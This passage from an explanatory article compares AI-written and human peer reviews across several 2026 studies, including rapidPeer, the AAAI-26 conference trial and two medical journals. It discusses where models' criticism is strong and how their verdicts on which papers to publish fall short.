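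Models can prefer text that other models wrote, so GPT-5.5's verdicts alone would be weak evidence. To test for this, King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in Claude's style. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the AI reviews kept their advantage, including when the two reviews were of similar length. The editors also favored the AI reviews. With thirty judgments, the margin of error for the share favoring AI runs from about 70% to 95%, still well above half.

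The editors hadn't read the drafts, however, so they could judge how helpful a criticism looked but often not whether it was true. The count of incorrect claims partly makes up for this. A claim counted as incorrect only if the draft contained evidence against it, so the count would leave out a mistake about other people's research or a trivial fault presented as a serious one. By this measure, the AI reviews contained about a third as many incorrect claims as the experts' reviews, and none of the AI reviews cited an invented source.

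An earlier study, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), found the opposite on accuracy. In it, 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than each paper's top-rated human reviewer, but the AI reviewers' correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported. That study used older models, including Claude Opus 4.5, and its scientists could reject a criticism that nothing in the paper directly contradicted. Both studies suggest that models can write criticism as useful as a good expert's. Whether models also make fewer mistakes than experts seems to depend on the model and on what counts as a mistake.

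### Accurate criticism with the wrong verdict

Under the rapidPeer instructions, reviewers were to help the author revise rather than focus on whether the paper suited a particular journal or met a particular standard. King and Worthington did not test whether either kind of review could identify the papers that deserved publication, or measure whether the advice improved the drafts.

A reviewer can give good advice and still reach the wrong verdict. Suppose, hypothetically, that two papers report trials of a migraine drug. The first trial assigned patients to the drug at random, but the paper has an unlabelled chart, leaves out two earlier studies and describes the dose unclearly. The second trial let patients choose whether to take the drug, so those who took it may have had milder migraines to begin with, but the paper has no other faults. A reviewer lists all three faults in the first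 paper and the one in the second, then recommends rejecting the first and publishing the second.

All four criticisms are true and useful to both authors, so this reviewer would get a perfect score if we counted only incorrect claims. But the two verdicts should be swapped, because the first author can fix everything in an afternoon, while no revision can fix the second trial.

Something similar happened with older models at three eye-medicine journals. In *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers*, Moshirfar, Han and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 review 300 manuscripts. Human reviewers rejected 73% of the manuscripts, and each model rejected 2%. One manuscript proposed a surgical technique. Human reviewers rejected it mainly because the technique added cost without a clear advantage over the standard operation, but the models recommended acceptance.

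The models' comments didn't separate the good manuscripts from the bad ones either. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), human comments averaged 0.24 for manuscripts that the editor later accepted and −1.05 for those he rejected. GPT-4o's comments averaged −0.06 for the accepted manuscripts and −0.02 for the rejected ones. These models also gave less specific criticism than people did, so the study is an outdated guide to how well models criticise. It still shows how an editor could receive a page of reasonable comments on every manuscript and learn almost nothing about which to publish.

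### Responses to the Harvard study

Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, collects several objections to the study's methods, some of them from other researchers:

- A win rate near 100% is so unusual in research that it should arouse suspicion.
- Almost all of the papers were quantitative.
- A language model produced the areas in which GPT-5.5 compared the reviews, and nobody checked them against areas that people had chosen.
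- The former editors may not have been experts on the papers' subjects.

The first objection is weaker than it looks, because a win rate doesn't measure the size of the difference. If every AI review were slightly more thorough than the human one, the AI reviews would win every pair. The objection about the areas is also uncertain, because Dolan describes the areas as rapidPeer's own and says GPT-5.5 decided only which ones applied to each paper. The areas also don't affect the editors' choices.

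The other two objections are stronger. King and Worthington say their collection ranges from statistical work to purely qualitative studies, but if it included few qualitative papers, the results are a poor guide to that kind of research. They acknowledge that they would need more evidence to extend their findings beyond rapidPeer and the social sciences. An editor from another field might also be impressed by a long, well-organised review that a specialist would find obvious. King and Worthington do not appear to have answered Erz directly.

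Erz nevertheless credits them with careful work and many checks, and thinks language models are excellent at reviewing papers. He has them review his own drafts before he shows colleagues. His main disagreement is with the idea that journals could therefore hand peer review over to models. King and Worthington's proposals are less drastic. In one, authors would submit an AI review with their paper and a letter explaining where they disagree with the review. An editor would still make the decision and could call in human reviewers for hard cases.

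Turner accepts the result for reviews meant to help authors improve a paper. In March 2026, he and two colleagues argued that AI should check the quality and consistency of reviews, while people should judge novelty and feasibility. He now thinks this division may have been "a little too conservative" for helping authors. He would still leave the decision about what to publish to an accountable person, because it is a judgment about what a field should read.

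Turner's argument for keeping a person in charge is about accountability, so it doesn't depend on how well models can tell which papers are better. He also describes a case in which a model was far from agreeable. The psychologist Paul Bloom, who edits *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, gave Claude a paper he had already submitted to a leading journal. Claude recommended rejection and asked for two more studies, and Bloom wished he had consulted it earlier.

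### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

The largest trial of AI reviewing so far also separated criticism from verdicts. AAAI, a major artificial-intelligence conference, added one AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 meeting. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe the system, which used OpenAI's GPT-5 and cost less than a dollar per paper. It worked in several stages:

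1. The model examined five aspects of the paper in turn: its story (the problem and the claimed contribution), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check the mathematics and search the web for related work.
2. It combined its findings into a draft review.
3. It checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims and then revised it.

The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and everyone could see that they came from an AI system. Authors and committee members filled in 5,834 questionnaires, each about one human or AI review, with answers from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The AI reviews did better on six of the nine questions asked about both kinds of review. The table shows the five largest advantages and all three disadvantages.

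| Statement about the review | Average for AI reviews minus average for human reviews |
|---|---|
| It accurately identified technical errors | +0.67 |
| It raised points I had not considered | +0.61 |
| It gave useful suggestions on presentation | +0.54 |
| It gave useful suggestions on research design | +0.49 |
| It was thorough | +0.48 |
| It overemphasised minor issues | 0.38 worse |
| It made technical errors of its own | 0.22 worse |
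| It gave wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |

These averages may make the AI reviews look better than they were compared with the human ones. Authors filled in 65% of the questionnaires about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. Many authors had just had a paper rejected, and if they judge any review more harshly than committee members do, their larger share of the responses would lower the human average. Biswas and colleagues also report the two groups separately, and committee members had a weaker preference for AI reviews than authors did. Responding was also voluntary, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond.

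In written comments about the trial, respondents most often complained that AI reviews misjudged a paper's novelty, significance or likely impact. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper, while 55.6% disagreed.

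Biswas and colleagues ran a test with planted faults on papers from the previous year's conference, and the results fit these complaints. The full system caught 76% of the faults in correctness but only 45% of those that affected a paper's significance. The stage that checked significance had caught 53% of the significance faults, so the final review sometimes left out a problem that the system had already found.

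*Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a separate study in which Verma and his colleagues gave 137 manuscripts from a 2017 language-technology conference, along with its reviewing guidelines, to six OpenAI models, including GPT-5. Four older models accepted nearly all of the manuscripts, and GPT-5 and o3 accepted about two-thirds. The conference accepted less than 25% of all its submissions that year, but it may have accepted a larger share of these 137, so GPT-5 may have been less lenient than the comparison suggests.

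### Two medical journals

Studies of medical journals differ on whether models write better reviews than people. Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok (*Postgraduate Medical Journal*, 2026) compared human and ChatGPT reviews of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*. According to King and Worthington's summary, the human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. Rajakumar and colleagues conclude that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgment and awareness of context.

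In a study at a cardiology journal, two editors rated AI reviews higher than human ones. Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a peer reviewer*, took 40 manuscripts, half accepted by the journal and half rejected. They used Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini to produce one AI review of each manuscript, plus one repeat. Two investigators rewrote the AI reviews and the 77 original human reviews in a common format to hide who had written them. The editors gave the AI reviews an average score of 13.2 out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4. The AI reviews scored clearly higher on five of seven criteria, including precision and suggestions for improvement.

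The two results don't necessarily conflict, because one study compared the range and detail of the points raised and the other asked editors to grade each review. The models and prompts may also have differed in quality. The cardiology study also compared the reviewers' verdicts with the journal's decisions. Zancanaro and colleagues counted any recommendation short of rejection as favourable, and used the majority recommendation when a manuscript had several human reviewers. The last column shows discrimination, calculated from their figures with the signal detection formula.

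| Reviewer | Accepted manuscripts recommended | Rejected manuscripts recommended | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 15 of 20 (75%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 0.9 |
| Human majority (ties excluded) | 14 of 16 (88%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1.3 |

The reviews that editors rated higher were no better at predicting the decision. With so few manuscripts, chance could easily explain the models' lower d′. The difference in overall accuracy (67.5% against 71.9%) has a margin of error of about 21 points either way. The study is therefore too small to support its conclusion that AI reviews are "non-inferior" to human ones on this measure.

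The comparison was also biased in both directions. The journal's editors had presumably read the human reviews before deciding, which favours the human reviewers. The models used a research mode that can search the web, and all 40 manuscripts have since appeared in print, so the models may have found published versions of some.

All 41 AI reviews recommended major revision or rejection, while 12% of the human reviews recommended minor revision or immediate acceptance, so the AI reviews did not seem too agreeable.

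### Comparing reviews and comparing papers

King and Worthington compared two reviewers on each draft. Testing whether a reviewer can tell stronger drafts from weaker ones requires comparing the same reviewer's reviews across drafts of different quality. A model could therefore write the better review of every one of the 124 drafts even if readers couldn't tell from its reviews which drafts were strongest.

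Better criticism should still help, because a judge who misses a fatal flaw can't take it into account. But accurate criticisms help distinguish strong papers from weak ones only if the reader can tell which criticisms are serious. The AAAI respondents' complaints about minor issues and the models' mediocre agreement with human scores both suggest that models most need to improve at judging how much each criticism matters.

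The rapidPeer collection could help to test this. It goes back to 2019, so many of the drafts have probably had time to reach a journal. Researchers could pair drafts on similar topics that ended up in journals of different standing, then ask editors to pick the stronger draft in each pair. Some editors would see only the AI reviews and others only the human ones. If the editors who saw the AI reviews chose correctly more often, better criticism would have helped them tell stronger drafts from weaker ones, even if the models' own verdicts remained poor.
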